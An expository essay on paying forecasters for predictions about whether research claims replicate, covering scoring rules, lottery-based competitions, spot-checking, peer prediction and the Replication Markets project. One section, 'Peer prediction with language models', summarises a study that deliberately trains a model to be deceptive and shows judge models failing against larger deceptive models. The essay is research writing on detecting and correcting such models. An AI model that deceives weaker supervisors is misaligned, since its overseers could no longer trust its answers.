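Paying in lottery tickets deals with the dishonesty directly. For a score of 0.91, the organiser gives the forecaster a 91% chance of the whole prize instead of 91% of the prize. The forecaster either wins the prize or doesn't, so anyone who wants it should maximise the chance of getting it, however much they dislike risk. Liu and Saona credit Nicolas Lambert with showing that random draws for fixed prizes can reveal exact probabilities without the organiser knowing people's attitudes to risk. With ordinary payments, the organiser can generally learn only whether a forecaster thinks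 a claim is more likely to hold up than to fail.

Tickets don't solve the effort problem. In the running example, careful reading raises the chance of winning from 2.5% to about 2.63%. A risk-neutral forecaster would need a prize of $3,750 for that improvement to be worth $5. For the cautious forecaster with θ = 0.001, it is worth at most $1.37 however large the prize, because each extra dollar matters less to them. Tickets would still keep this forecaster's reports honest, but no prize would be large enough to get them to read the paper carefully.

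### Why prizes for rank reward exaggeration

Many organisers give prizes only to the forecasters with the best scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that one big prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to administer. But a forecaster competing for it wants the highest score in the group, and the report most likely to achieve that differs from the one with the best expected score.

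In their example, one forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports more than 90% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a case in which the best forecaster cannot win by reporting honestly. An event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%, so Bob wins if it happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

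Exaggeration pays best when few claims resolve. Suppose that every claim has a 70% chance of holding up, and that one forecaster reports 70% each time while a rival reports 95%. The rival gets the better total score only if more than 82.5% of the resolved claims hold up:

| Resolved claims | Chance that the exaggerator wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 30 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

In a large field, a forecaster can do much better by exaggerating, even with only an 8% chance of winning. If 99 honest rivals all report 70% and split the prize when they tie for first, a forecaster who also reports 70% gets a 1% share.

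Andrew Landgraf used this kind of strategy to win a 2017 contest run by Kaggle, a company that hosts data science competitions. Entrants predicted the result of every possible pairing in a US college basketball tournament. Landgraf modelled the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Frongillo and colleagues report that the contest had 442 forecasters and 2,278 events, one for each possible pairing of 68 teams. A knockout tournament with 68 teams has only 67 games, so about 3% of the forecasts could be resolved, close to the 1 in 30 in the examples above.

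### A competition decided by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can make honest reporting strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. A forecaster can submit infinitely many reports, but there are only finitely many sets of outcomes in which they might win, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases.

Their solution is to choose the winner by lottery. In the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), each of n forecasters starts with an equal chance of the prize, which then changes according to how their score compares with everyone else's. For one resolved claim, forecaster i wins with probability

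1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − average S of the others),

where S is 1 minus the Brier score. The other forecasters' scores don't depend on i's report, so the only way for i to improve this chance is to raise their own expected score, and an honest report does that best. In the example with Alice, Bob and Charlie, Alice now has a 39% chance of winning whatever happens. Bob and Charlie each have a 51% chance if the event goes their way and 11% if it doesn't, or 31% on average.

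With several claims, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them. The organiser can get the same result by picking one claim at random and running the lottery on that claim alone, so checking a single claim can be enough to keep forecasts honest on thousands. This works even if the claims are related, and forecasters' attitudes to risk don't matter because there is only one prize. The most accurate forecaster always has the best chance of winning.

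No forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of forecasters, so with 100 forecasters the best has at most a 2% chance. The reward for effort is also small. If each of the 100 reads the same 30 claims, at the same cost and benefit as before, the prize has to be at least $375,000 to motivate $15,000 worth of reading.

A second version, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery for every resolved claim and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of resolved claims grows. But the claims must be independent, and forecasters must believe that nothing about one claim is informative about another.

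I-ELF may need a great many checks. Witkowski and colleagues derive a number that is always sufficient, and Frongillo and colleagues later reduced it. Frongillo and colleagues also propose an alternative in which each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to e^(η × total score), with η set very low so that no single report matters much. It isn't exactly honest, but with the settings used below, any sensible report would be within 0.4 percentage points of the forecaster's belief. These are the sufficient numbers for a 90% chance of picking the best forecaster, or one within 0.04 of the best on the Brier scale:

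| Method | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| I-ELF, original bound | 526,000 claims | 93 million claims |
| I-ELF, improved bound | 166,000 claims | 2.6 million claims |
| Frongillo and colleagues' alternative | 662,000 claims | 950,000 claims |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a real competition might need far fewer checks. But an organiser with 100 or 250 checks can't rely on any of these guarantees.

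Related claims make the task harder. In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) find that if each claim is strongly related to up to b others, the number of resolved claims required by their guarantee for the alternative method grows with b². Groups of five would multiply that number by 25. They also describe a case that could easily arise in replication, in which nobody knows whether a field's replication rate is 25% or 75%, and both are equally likely. A forecaster who reports 50% for every claim is perfectly accurate given what anyone could know. But if one rival reports 25% for every claim and another reports 75%, one of them will look better than this forecaster after enough checks.

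For play-money markets, Witkowski and colleagues suggest a simpler fix: draw one winner, with each trader's chance proportional to their final account balance. Traders then do best by maximising their expected balance and have no reason to gamble on finishing first.

### Checking some reports more often than others

Another way to save money is to let the chance of a check depend on the report. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) study this in courses where students grade one another's work and a teaching assistant checks some of the grades. A student can make the effort to look at an assignment or make up a grade. There are two possible grades, and the student earns a reward only if the assistant checks the assignment and gives it the same grade.

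In one worked case, 80% of assignments are good, students and assistants judge each assignment correctly 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of looking at an assignment. Three students grade each assignment. A lazy student who always reports "good" will match the assistant 74% of the time, while one who looks and reports honestly will match 82% of the time. Because this advantage is small, the assistant would have to check 50% of assignments to make looking worthwhile if every report had the same chance of being checked.

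The best design checks about 10% of "good" reports and 29% of "bad" ones. If looking costs $1 and the reward is $25, the expected earnings are:

| Strategy | Expected earnings after costs |
|---|---|
| Always report "good" without looking | $1.88 |
| Always report "bad" without looking | $1.88 |
| Look and report honestly | $1.88 |

Honesty is just as profitable as either lazy strategy, and checking slightly more often would make it more profitable than both. The assistant now has to grade only 18% of assignments instead of 50%. The design saves grading by making the lazy answer, "good", less likely to earn a reward. Inverse-probability payment, which divides the reward by the chance of a check, would cancel this effect, so it can't be combined with this design.

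The assistant must sometimes ignore a grade they have already given. If one student reports "bad" and another reports "good", the assistant may grade the assignment to check the first student without using that grade to reward the second. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that using every available grade for every student would increase the total work. The saving also shrinks as more students grade each assignment, and with ten students per assignment the assistant has to grade 23% of assignments.

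The design depends on knowing how common each grade is and how accurate the graders are. It also allows only two reports, whereas a forecaster can report any probability. And it saves nothing when both grades are equally common, because neither is the obvious answer for someone who makes no effort. It would therefore be better suited to a check that most claims pass, such as approximate reproduction in SCORE, than to replication, which only about half passed.

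## Paying for forecasts on claims that are never checked

Replication results in SCORE took about a year to arrive, and most claims would never have one. Without a result, an organiser can score each forecast against a stand-in outcome built from other people's forecasts, an approach economists call peer prediction. Liu and colleagues adopted a peer prediction scheme for Replication Markets, which used it to award monthly prizes long before any replication had finished.

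The simplest stand-in comes from one other forecaster, whom the organiser picks at random. The organiser then tosses a coin weighted by that person's report, so a report of 80% gives a stand-in of "holds up" with 80% probability. Suppose the stand-in is wrong for 20% of the claims that hold up and 30% of the claims that fail.

Scoring forecasts directly against this stand-in would distort them. A forecaster who gives a claim a 70% chance of holding up expects the stand-in to be "holds up" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the best report under the Brier score is 65%. Someone certain that the claim will hold up should report 80%, and someone certain that it will fail should report 30%.

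### Correcting for the stand-in's errors

Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, remove this distortion with a formula that uses two error rates:

- e₁ is the chance that the stand-in is "fails" when the claim would hold up.
- e₀ is the chance that the stand-in is "holds up" when the claim would fail.

Write s₁ for the Brier score that a forecast would earn if the claim held up, and s₀ for its score if the claim failed. The surrogate score is

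- [(1 − e₀)s₁ − e₁s₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the stand-in is "holds up"
- [(1 − e₁)s₀ − e₀s₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the stand-in is "fails".

With e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.3, the denominator is 0.5. A forecast of 70% has s₁ = 0.09 and s₀ = 0.49, so its surrogate score is (0.7 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.5 = −0.07 if the stand-in is "holds up", and (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.3 × 0.09) / 0.5 = 0.73 if it is "fails". Neither number is a possible Brier score for this forecast, but they average out correctly:

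| True outcome | Chance of −0.07 | Chance of 0.73 | Average surrogate score | True Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds up | 80% | 20% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fails | 30% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The same thing happens with any forecast and any error rates that don't add up to 1. If the claim holds up, the stand-in is right with probability 1 − e₁ and wrong with probability e₁. Weighting the two formulas by these chances makes the s₀ terms cancel and leaves

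[(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀] × s₁ / (1 − e₀ − e₁) = s₁,

because the expression in square brackets equals 1 − e₀ − e₁. If the claim fails, the s₁ terms cancel instead and the average is s₀. The expected surrogate score is therefore the expected Brier score, and an honest report is best for the same reason as before.

The correction makes payments noisier. It divides the ordinary difference between a forecast's two possible scores by 1 − e₀ − e₁, so the scores for a 70% forecast are 0.80 apart instead of 0.40. When the stand-in comes from the crowd, this denominator is the gap between the average forecast on claims that hold up (here 80%) and on claims that fail (30%). The gap may be smaller for replication forecasters. Prices in the four early replication projects averaged 0.63, and 49% of the findings replicated. Those figures would fit averages of 71% for the findings that replicated and 55%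 for the others. A gap of 0.16 would multiply differences in score by about six, compared with 20 for inverse-probability payment when the organiser checks one claim in twenty.

### Estimating the error rates from forecasts alone

The organiser doesn't know the error rates in advance, but can estimate them from how often forecasters agree. For each claim, the organiser picks three forecasters and tosses a weighted coin for each. Let α be the share of claims for which the first toss is "holds up", β the share for which the first two both are, and γ the share for which all three are. If a fraction p of the claims would hold up, then

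α = p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀

β = p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₀²

γ = p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₀³.

These are three equations in three unknowns. For example, if α = 0.5, β = 0.31 and γ = 0.221, one solution is p = 0.4, e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.3. If the forecasts were unrelated, two tosses would both be "holds up" for 25% of claims rather than 31%. The method attributes the extra agreement to the forecasters' knowledge of the truth.

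The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which 60% of the claims hold up and the forecasters are usually wrong. Liu and colleagues choose between the two by assuming that the organiser knows whether most claims hold up. They suggest this is usually easy to know and give replication as an example. It would have been hard to know in SCORE because the estimated replication rate was too close to one half. An organiser could instead assume that forecasts are higher on average for claims that hold up, but this assumes that the crowd is not systematically wrong.

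The method also depends on three other conditions:

- The claims are independent and similar in advance, such as studies from the same journal and year, and each forecaster is equally skilled on all of them.
- Once the truth about a claim is fixed, one forecaster's error says nothing about another's.
- Each forecaster turns beliefs into reports in the same way for every claim.

Under these conditions, honest reporting is best whatever the other forecasters do, as long as there are enough claims and forecasters and the others' reports carry some information. The estimates become more accurate as the numbers of claims and forecasters grow. If the estimated denominator is close to zero, the organiser should pay nothing, because dividing by it could produce enormous scores.

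### When forecasters share a mistake

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose that a forecaster finds a coding error in a well-known paper and gives its main claim a 10% chance of holding up. The forecaster also knows that everyone else has missed the error and that their forecasts will average 80%. With the error rates above, these are the expected scores:

| Report | Expected Brier score if the claim is checked | Expected surrogate score |
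|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by reporting certainty that the claim will hold up. This forecaster's knowledge would be especially useful to a programme that assesses research, but the surrogate score gives them a reason to hide it.

A habit that forecasters share can mislead the organiser about the whole set of claims. Suppose forecasters give every large-sample study 80% and every other study 30%, and sample size is unrelated to whether the claims are true. If 40% of the studies have large samples, α, β and γ are the same as in the example above. The organiser would infer error rates of 0.2 and 0.3 from forecasts that contain no information about which claims are true. Forecasters would then be paid most for reporting 100% for every large-sample study and 0% for every other study.

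Cruder coordination is easier to detect. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, consider forecasters who agree to report 100% for everything. The equations then give e₁ = 0 and e₀ = 1, which add up to 1, so everyone is paid nothing. But this test only detects reports that don't vary usefully from claim to claim, so it can't distinguish agreement about sample size from agreement about the truth.

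A random sample of checks could help, because the organiser could compare the stand-ins with the results and calculate the error rates directly. In the sample-size example, both rates would come out at about 0.5, which would expose the problem. If 75 of the checked claims held up and 75 failed, error rates of 0.2 and 0.3 would each have a standard error of about 0.05. Knowing the error rates wouldn't help the forecaster who found the coding error, because accurate averages don't show that the crowd is wrong about one particular claim.

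Liu and Chen tested their estimates on questions with known answers. Their results varied widely by subject:

| Questions | True e₁ and e₀ | Estimated e₁ and e₀ | True denominator | Estimated denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals (one of three groups) | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| General knowledge | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Skin lesions | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
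| Art prices (one of two groups) | 0.26, 0.67 | 0.23, 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The general-knowledge crowd was barely better than chance, but the method treated it as fairly well informed. Shared misconceptions would produce this pattern because they increase agreement without increasing accuracy. Small samples may also have contributed, since only 39 people answered the general-knowledge questions and 25 judged the skin lesions.

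Liu and colleagues (2023) compared surrogate scores with true scores on a larger collection of 14 datasets. In nine of them, the correlation between forecasters' surrogate and true Brier scores was above 0.8. The surrogate scores were about 20% too low on average, which made forecasters look more accurate than they were. Half of the datasets came from geopolitical forecasting, where the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions. In the other half, the majority was right on 58% to 76%. Replication is closer to this second group, since markets were right 73% of the time.

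Peer scores can also help an organiser combine forecasts. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, ranked forecasters by peer score and averaged only the top 10% on each question, or the top ten people if that was more. Across the same three sources of data, this was more consistently accurate than four standard methods, including a simple average. The choice among five peer scores made no significant difference. Combining forecasts this way demands less of peer scores than using them to set payments, because the forecasters in these datasets had no reason to tailor their reports to the scoring method.

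### How peer comparison can increase the number of checks

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that adding peer comparison to random checks can increase the number of checks needed. Its main example, like Zarkoob and colleagues', is students grading one another's work.

Each student can make the effort to read an essay carefully or just glance at its length and formatting. Length and formatting may be unrelated to quality, but they look the same to every student. Students who grade on formatting will therefore agree with one another more often than students who read the essay, since careful readers sometimes differ.

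Gao and colleagues' spot-checking mechanism gets a trusted grade for each essay with probability p and pays students according to how well their own grades match it. For essays without a trusted grade, they compare a flat fee with a peer-prediction payment.

The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that forecasters judge whether claims will hold up, that half of them do, and that careful reading costs $1.50 per claim. A careful reader matches the result of a check 80% of the time. A superficial feature, such as a striking title, is present in half of the papers and matches the result only 50% of the time. The organiser pays $20 times the rate of agreement above the 50% expected by chance, both for matching a check and for matching another forecaster:

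| What everyone does | Average pay on a checked claim | Average peer payment on an unchecked claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | $6.00 | $3.60 |
| Follows the superficial feature | $0 | $10.00 |

Two careful readers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), 18 points above chance, while two people who follow the feature always agree, 50 points above chance.

With a flat fee for unchecked claims, the effort condition is the same as before and doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Reading is worthwhile if p × $6 is at least $1.50, so the organiser has to check at least 25% of claims. With peer payments and the same 25% of checks, a careful group would earn $2.70 per claim after costs, while a superficial group would earn $7.50. The organiser would have to check 64% of claims before the careful group earned as much as the superficial one, and 72% before a member of a superficial group could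 gain by being the only one to start reading.

Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that, if nothing were checked and honest reporting took no effort, a peer scheme would let everyone earn more by settling on the free information than by reporting honestly. Then making honesty the best-paid arrangement for the group takes at least as many checks as making it each person's best choice with a flat fee. They show that this premise holds, with a technical restriction in some cases, for every peer scheme they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how people's information is distributed. They also prove that no such scheme can guarantee that honesty pays best if people have more than one kind of information to report.

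Surrogate scoring came later and isn't among the schemes they examined, but the sample-size example shows that it has a similar weakness.

The result assumes that the free information is identical for everyone and unrelated to quality, although Gao and colleagues say that their results extend to several kinds of information that differ in how much effort they take and how much they reveal about quality. It also assumes that the organiser wants to minimise checks and doesn't care how large the payments are, as with course grades or virtual points. The payment formula is assumed to be fixed, with each claim paid for separately and the chance of a check independent of the reports. The comparison also holds peer schemes to a demanding standard, because honesty must be better for the group than shared laziness, and it isn't enough for a scheme to keep people honest when they already are.

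Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they settled on the lazy arrangement, colluding on uninformative answers. They also report that checks with a flat fee worked well in the three years they had used them in a large class.

### How many checks peer comparison can replace

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rates a peer scheme by the share of tasks that would have to be checked to motivate people equally well. A scheme that motivates people as well as checking 40% of tasks has a spot check equivalence of 0.4. A value of 1 means the scheme does as well as checking everything, and 0 means it does no better than paying at random. The paper compares schemes by the total payment needed to keep everyone at a given level of effort.

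This payment depends on how clearly a person's score reflects their effort. A small prize is enough if working slightly harder raises the average score by a lot compared with its random variation. Xu and colleagues prove that, when scores and the quality of work are normally distributed, this measure is equivalent to the correlation between the two, which is easier to calculate when some true answers are known.

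They simulated 50 workers and 500 tasks, with 50 tasks per worker and five workers per task. Each task had four possible answers. At full effort, a worker chose the right one between 67% and 87% of the time, depending on the task, and at zero effort the worker guessed at random. Effort e cost e², and workers' pay was proportional to the number of others they outscored. At an effort level of 0.6, where workers were right about 55% of the time, the results were:

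| Scheme | What it rewards | Equivalent share of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Matching another worker's answer | Over 60% |
| Peer truth serum | The same, with more for rarer answers | Over 60% |
| Correlated agreement | Matching more often than chance would predict | Slightly under 50% |
| Two mutual-information schemes | Answers that help predict another worker's | Slightly under 50% |

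A value of 60% means that comparing workers with one another was as useful as knowing the true answer to 300 of the 500 tasks. The values were much lower when everyone made little effort, because each worker's score then depended on the others' noisy answers. Giving each worker more tasks improved the correlated-agreement and mutual-information schemes but didn't affect the other two.

### Where the two papers disagree

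Xu and colleagues argue that their results "refute, or at least qualify" the claim in Gao and colleagues' subtitle that peer prediction makes things worse. They point to three differences between the models.

The first is the form of payment. Xu and colleagues pay workers through a tournament, which often motivates more effort for the same money than separate payments for each task. They assume workers report honestly, but acknowledge that a tournament may give people a reason not to.

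The second is that Gao and colleagues fix the size of the payments. Larger payments for matching a check would reduce the number of checks needed, but they wouldn't necessarily change which scheme needs fewer. In the example above, multiplying the reward for matching a check by ten reduces the share of claims that must be checked from 25% to 2.5% with a flat fee, and from 64% to about 12% with peer payments.

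The third difference matters most. Lazy workers guess independently and rarely agree in Xu and colleagues' simulation, whereas in Gao and colleagues' model they all see the same free information and always agree. Xu and colleagues object that the theorem's premise amounts to assuming that peer prediction is worth no checks. But Gao and colleagues derive that premise from the shared free information for the schemes they cover, so the dispute is about how common such information is. Xu and colleagues accept that it exists in many real settings and that the criticism may still be strong. Their example is people who rate answers from a language model and find it easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

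The two papers also have different standards for how a group should behave. In the example with the striking titles, a forecaster surrounded by careful readers earns $3.60 on each unchecked claim by reading, or $2.10 after costs, and nothing on average by following the title. Peer payments can therefore keep a careful group reading without any checks, the kind of stability that Xu and colleagues measure. These payments alone can't get a superficial group to start reading, which Gao and colleagues require.

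Forecasts about research seem closer to Gao and colleagues' case. According to Liu and colleagues, every forecaster in Replication Markets saw the same summary of a claim and its key statistics, with a link to the full paper. Those statistics may help predict replication, but they also let forecasters agree without opening the paper. An equivalence of 50% or 60% from workers who guess independently is therefore a poor guide to how many replications such a programme could skip.

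One response is to reward people for knowing more than the superficial answer. Xu and colleagues describe a scheme by Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck that pays careful workers extra for predicting what less careful ones will say. The scheme assumes that careful workers also know what less careful ones would notice, but not the reverse.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models, whose answers may be too difficult for their supervisors to check. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is

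ln(probability after) − ln(probability before).

If its answer raises the expert's estimate from 50% to 80%, the score is about 0.47, and if the estimate falls to 30%, the score is about −0.51. The expert only needs to know how one answer affects the likelihood of another, not which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on questions from 85 subject areas with models of 135 million to 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, they took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive and trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. Language models asked to judge the answers directly, which is the more common method, did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size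 difference was more than a hundredfold.

These results concern answers to questions, not probabilities that research claims will hold up, but the method could be extended to forecasts. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, they are paid the most when they all answer honestly. If their starting beliefs differ, a large and varied enough pool makes honesty approximately stable, meaning that no model can gain much by being dishonest while the others stay honest.

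The proofs assume that each model has only one private answer to report, so they don't cover models that could also agree by relying on something easier to assess, such as a journal's prestige. Models trained on much of the same text may also make the same mistakes, in which case adding more of them to the pool would increase agreement without making the forecasts more accurate.

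## Replication Markets: 3,000 forecast claims and a few replications

Replication Markets combined the two ways of paying forecasters. It paid for survey forecasts each month by comparing them with everyone else's, and it paid for market bets at the end of the project, based on the claims researchers had replicated by then. Charles Twardy led the team, one of two that DARPA funded to collect human forecasts for SCORE. The other team, the repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne, had groups discuss claims and then combined their estimates.

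*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes the plan that Replication Markets registered before collecting forecasts, and its later changes to that plan. The Center for Open Science supplied the claims and arranged the replications. It planned about 100 direct replications, in which researchers repeat a study with newly collected data. It did not tell the team running the markets which claims it had chosen, so traders couldn't find out from them.

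### How a round worked

Forecasters assessed the claims in ten rounds of about 300 each. Each round had a week of surveys followed by two weeks of trading, and the first round began on 9 September 2019. Before that, in a "round 0", forecasters predicted the replication rate for SCORE as a whole, for six groups of fields and for five publication periods.

In the surveys, forecasters assessed claims in batches of ten, usually from the same journal. For each claim, they gave the probability that a large direct replication would succeed, guessed how many other forecasters would answer above 50%, and rated how plausible the claim itself was.

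In the markets, a "yes" share was worth one point if researchers tried to replicate the claim and it held up, and a "no" share was worth one point if it didn't. Both were worth nothing if nobody tried. Every trader started each round with 300 points, plus a bonus of up to 30% for taking part regularly. Traders lost any points they hadn't invested when the market closed.

That last rule let the team pay one point per winning share instead of 1/π. Points had no use outside the market, so traders had to spend them on shares and compared those shares only with one another. The team also divided the prize money in proportion to points earned, so multiplying everyone's points by 30 would not have changed anyone's prize. Traders could still treat the price as a probability as long as every claim had the same chance of selection.

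Opening prices depended on the p-value in the original paper. A claim with a p-value of 0.001 or less opened at 80%, one between 0.001 and 0.01 at 40%, and one above 0.01 at 30%. The team took these figures from earlier replication projects. In the blog posts collected as *Replication*, Twardy put the rule's accuracy at 60–70%. The team had originally planned to open each market at the survey forecast, but this would have made the experiment messy.

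The team sent DARPA ten different scores for each claim, including the closing price and the average price over the second half of the trading period. In earlier replication markets, nearly all of the improvement in accuracy had come in the first 31 hours, and later trades had mostly added noise.

### The prize money

The registered plan set aside about two-thirds of the prize money for the markets and one-third for the surveys:

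| Forecasts | Prize pool | How the team divided it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly surveys | $160 per batch of ten claims | $80, $40, $20 and $20 to the top four by surrogate score |
| Monthly markets | About $9,000 per round, or $900 per resolved claim | In proportion to points earned |
| Round 0 survey | $960 | $80 to each of the top six, $40 to the next six, $20 to the next twelve |
| Round 0 market | $4,320, or $360 per question | In proportion to points earned |

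With 30 batches in a round, the survey prizes came to $4,800 a month. The team announced them only after that round's markets had closed, so that people's survey results wouldn't affect how they traded.

Just before round 1, the team switched the survey prizes from the Brier score to a rank-sum score, which rewards forecasters for ranking claims correctly. SCORE's evaluators planned to judge the teams mainly on a similar measure. Because the prizes went to the top four, forecasters still had the usual reason to exaggerate their forecasts.

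Liu and colleagues saw participation rise after the monthly prizes began, but the available counts don't clearly show an increase. Round 1 attracted 508 registered forecasters, 218 of whom made 1,729 trades. Some months later more than 1,500 people had registered, but only about 150 were active.

The survey prizes also attracted cheats. In round 8 the team discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the survey responses. If the team had missed it, the attackers would have won some prizes and changed some forecasts, though fewer than the team had feared.

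### What it was worth to correct a price

A trader with 300 points wants the shares with the highest expected return. For each point spent on a "yes" share, that return is

π × belief / price,

where belief is the trader's probability that the claim will hold up if someone tries to replicate it. For a "no" share it is π × (1 − belief) / (1 − price). If π is the same for every claim, it doesn't affect the comparison, and the trader looks for the shares that are most underpriced.

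Suppose a claim trades at 40% and a trader believes 60%. The market maker used the logarithmic rule with base 2 and b set to 100, so pushing the price up to 60% would take about 58 points and buy 117 shares. A trader would have enough points to do this for about five claims in a round. If the 60% estimate is right, these points would earn 20% more on average than points spent on a correctly priced share.

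That advantage is worth little money. If all 218 traders in round 1 invested 300 points, the planned pool of $9,000 would come to about $41 each, or 14 cents per point. Finding the 20-point error would then be worth about $1.60. In the earlier example, reading a paper carefully took $5 worth of time. At that rate, a trader would lose money by reading carefully even if every paper revealed an error this large, but could still profit by skimming.

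### Guessing which claims will be checked

The formula also gives traders a reason to think about π. Suppose a trader thinks Claim A is correctly priced at 70%, but that Claim B, which trades at 40%, should be at 60%.

| Share | Return per 100 points if both claims have a 1-in-30 chance | Return per 100 points if A has a 1-in-15 chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" on A | 3.3 points | 6.7 points |
| "Yes" on B | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

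If A and B are equally likely to be selected, the trader buys B and moves its price towards 60%. But if the trader guesses that A is twice as likely to be selected, A becomes the better buy, even though its price is already correct. A trader who bought only "yes" shares could spend 217 points on A, pushing its price from 70% to 93%, before B became an equally good buy.

The trader would do even better by buying "yes" and "no" shares in A in pairs, if the platform allowed it, because a pair is a bet only on whether A is selected. The trader could put all 300 points into pairs without moving the price of A, and so without reducing the return. The price of A would stay correct, but the price of B would stay at 40% and never reflect what the trader knew about B.

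The trader earns a third more from A than from B if the guess about selection is right, and a third less if A is no more likely to be selected than B.

A forecaster could make a reasonable guess about which claims were more likely to be checked, since repeating an online survey takes far less time than repeating a study that followed families for ten years. Liu and colleagues also describe the selection as a stratified random sample, meaning that the organisers drew separately from different groups of claims. The chance of being checked may have differed between groups. Dividing each payment by the claim's own chance of being checked, π, would have removed the incentive to guess, but the plan paid one point per winning share on every claim.

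### What a shared pool does to the incentives

Twardy contrasted Replication Markets with betting on horses, where every dollar one person wins is a dollar someone else loses. In Replication Markets, the market maker supplied the points, so everyone who moved a price in the right direction could earn some. But the dollars came from a fixed pool, so the more points other traders earned, the less each point was worth.

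The proofs that honest trading is best assume that a point always has the same value. With a shared pool, a trader should care more about winning when others lose. Suppose ten claims resolve in a round, for a pool of $9,000, and other traders will earn 1,800 points on nine of them. The tenth trades at 70%, and other traders hold 360 "yes" shares and 40 "no" shares in it. A trader who agrees with the price has 10 points to spend on this claim:

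| Purchase | Shares | Expected points | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 14.3 | 10 | $41 |
| "No" | 33.3 | 10 | $48 |

Both purchases earn the same number of points on average, but the "no" shares pay off when most other traders have lost, so each point is then worth a larger part of the pool. Traders who put the chance of replication at 70% would keep buying "no" shares until the price had fallen to about 67%.

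An error of three points is tolerable, and it would shrink if more claims resolved but grow quickly if fewer did. If this claim were the only one to resolve, with a pool of $900, the same 10 points would win an expected $24 on "yes" and $123 on "no". Sharing a pool therefore keeps honest trading close to the best strategy only when each claim contributes a small part of the total.

The pool let the team know in advance how much each resolved claim would cost, but it also discouraged cooperation. Dreber told forecasters in the invitation that they could discuss claims with other players, yet anyone who shared a useful observation helped others earn points and so reduced the value of their own points.

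### Changes from round 6

In December 2019, SCORE's evaluators proposed a broader definition of replication. Shares in the first five rounds paid only if researchers collected new data. From round 6 they also paid if researchers tested the claim on existing data that the original study hadn't used. This must have changed the odds of a payout for many claims. Shares in a finding about national economic growth, which nobody can test by recruiting volunteers, had little chance of paying in the first five rounds and a better chance afterwards.

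An extra ethics review delayed the round 6 markets until 13 April 2020. The team then lowered that round's pool from $900 to $750 per resolved claim, and expected about 125 claims to resolve under the new definition. Paying out on 125 claims would cost $93,750, close to the $90,000 that 100 claims would have cost at the old rate.

The team also revised its formula for adjusting market prices. Prices averaged about 50%, while the round 0 markets had predicted a replication rate of about 45%. The original formula, meant to correct this optimism, lowered the average to 35%, so the team changed it to adjust the forecasts for particular claims without lowering them all. SCORE eventually replicated 49% of the papers it tested, which suggests that the average price had needed little adjustment.

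### How the most successful trader played

Alvaro de Menard skimmed 2,578 of the papers, spending about two and a half minutes on each. He finished first in three of the ten survey rounds and six of the ten market rounds. *Forecasting Newsletter* (2021) summarises his account of making $10,000 from the project under the name "unipedal".

Skimming the papers would have taken about 107 hours, so the most successful participant in the markets earned roughly $93 an hour, not counting the time he spent trading. If he had spent $5 worth of time reading each paper carefully, it would have cost him $12,890, more than he won.

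De Menard began with a simple statistical model of which studies replicate. He dropped it in later rounds because he found that predicting price movements was more profitable than betting on his own best guess. He automated his trades once the team let users connect their own software to the market.

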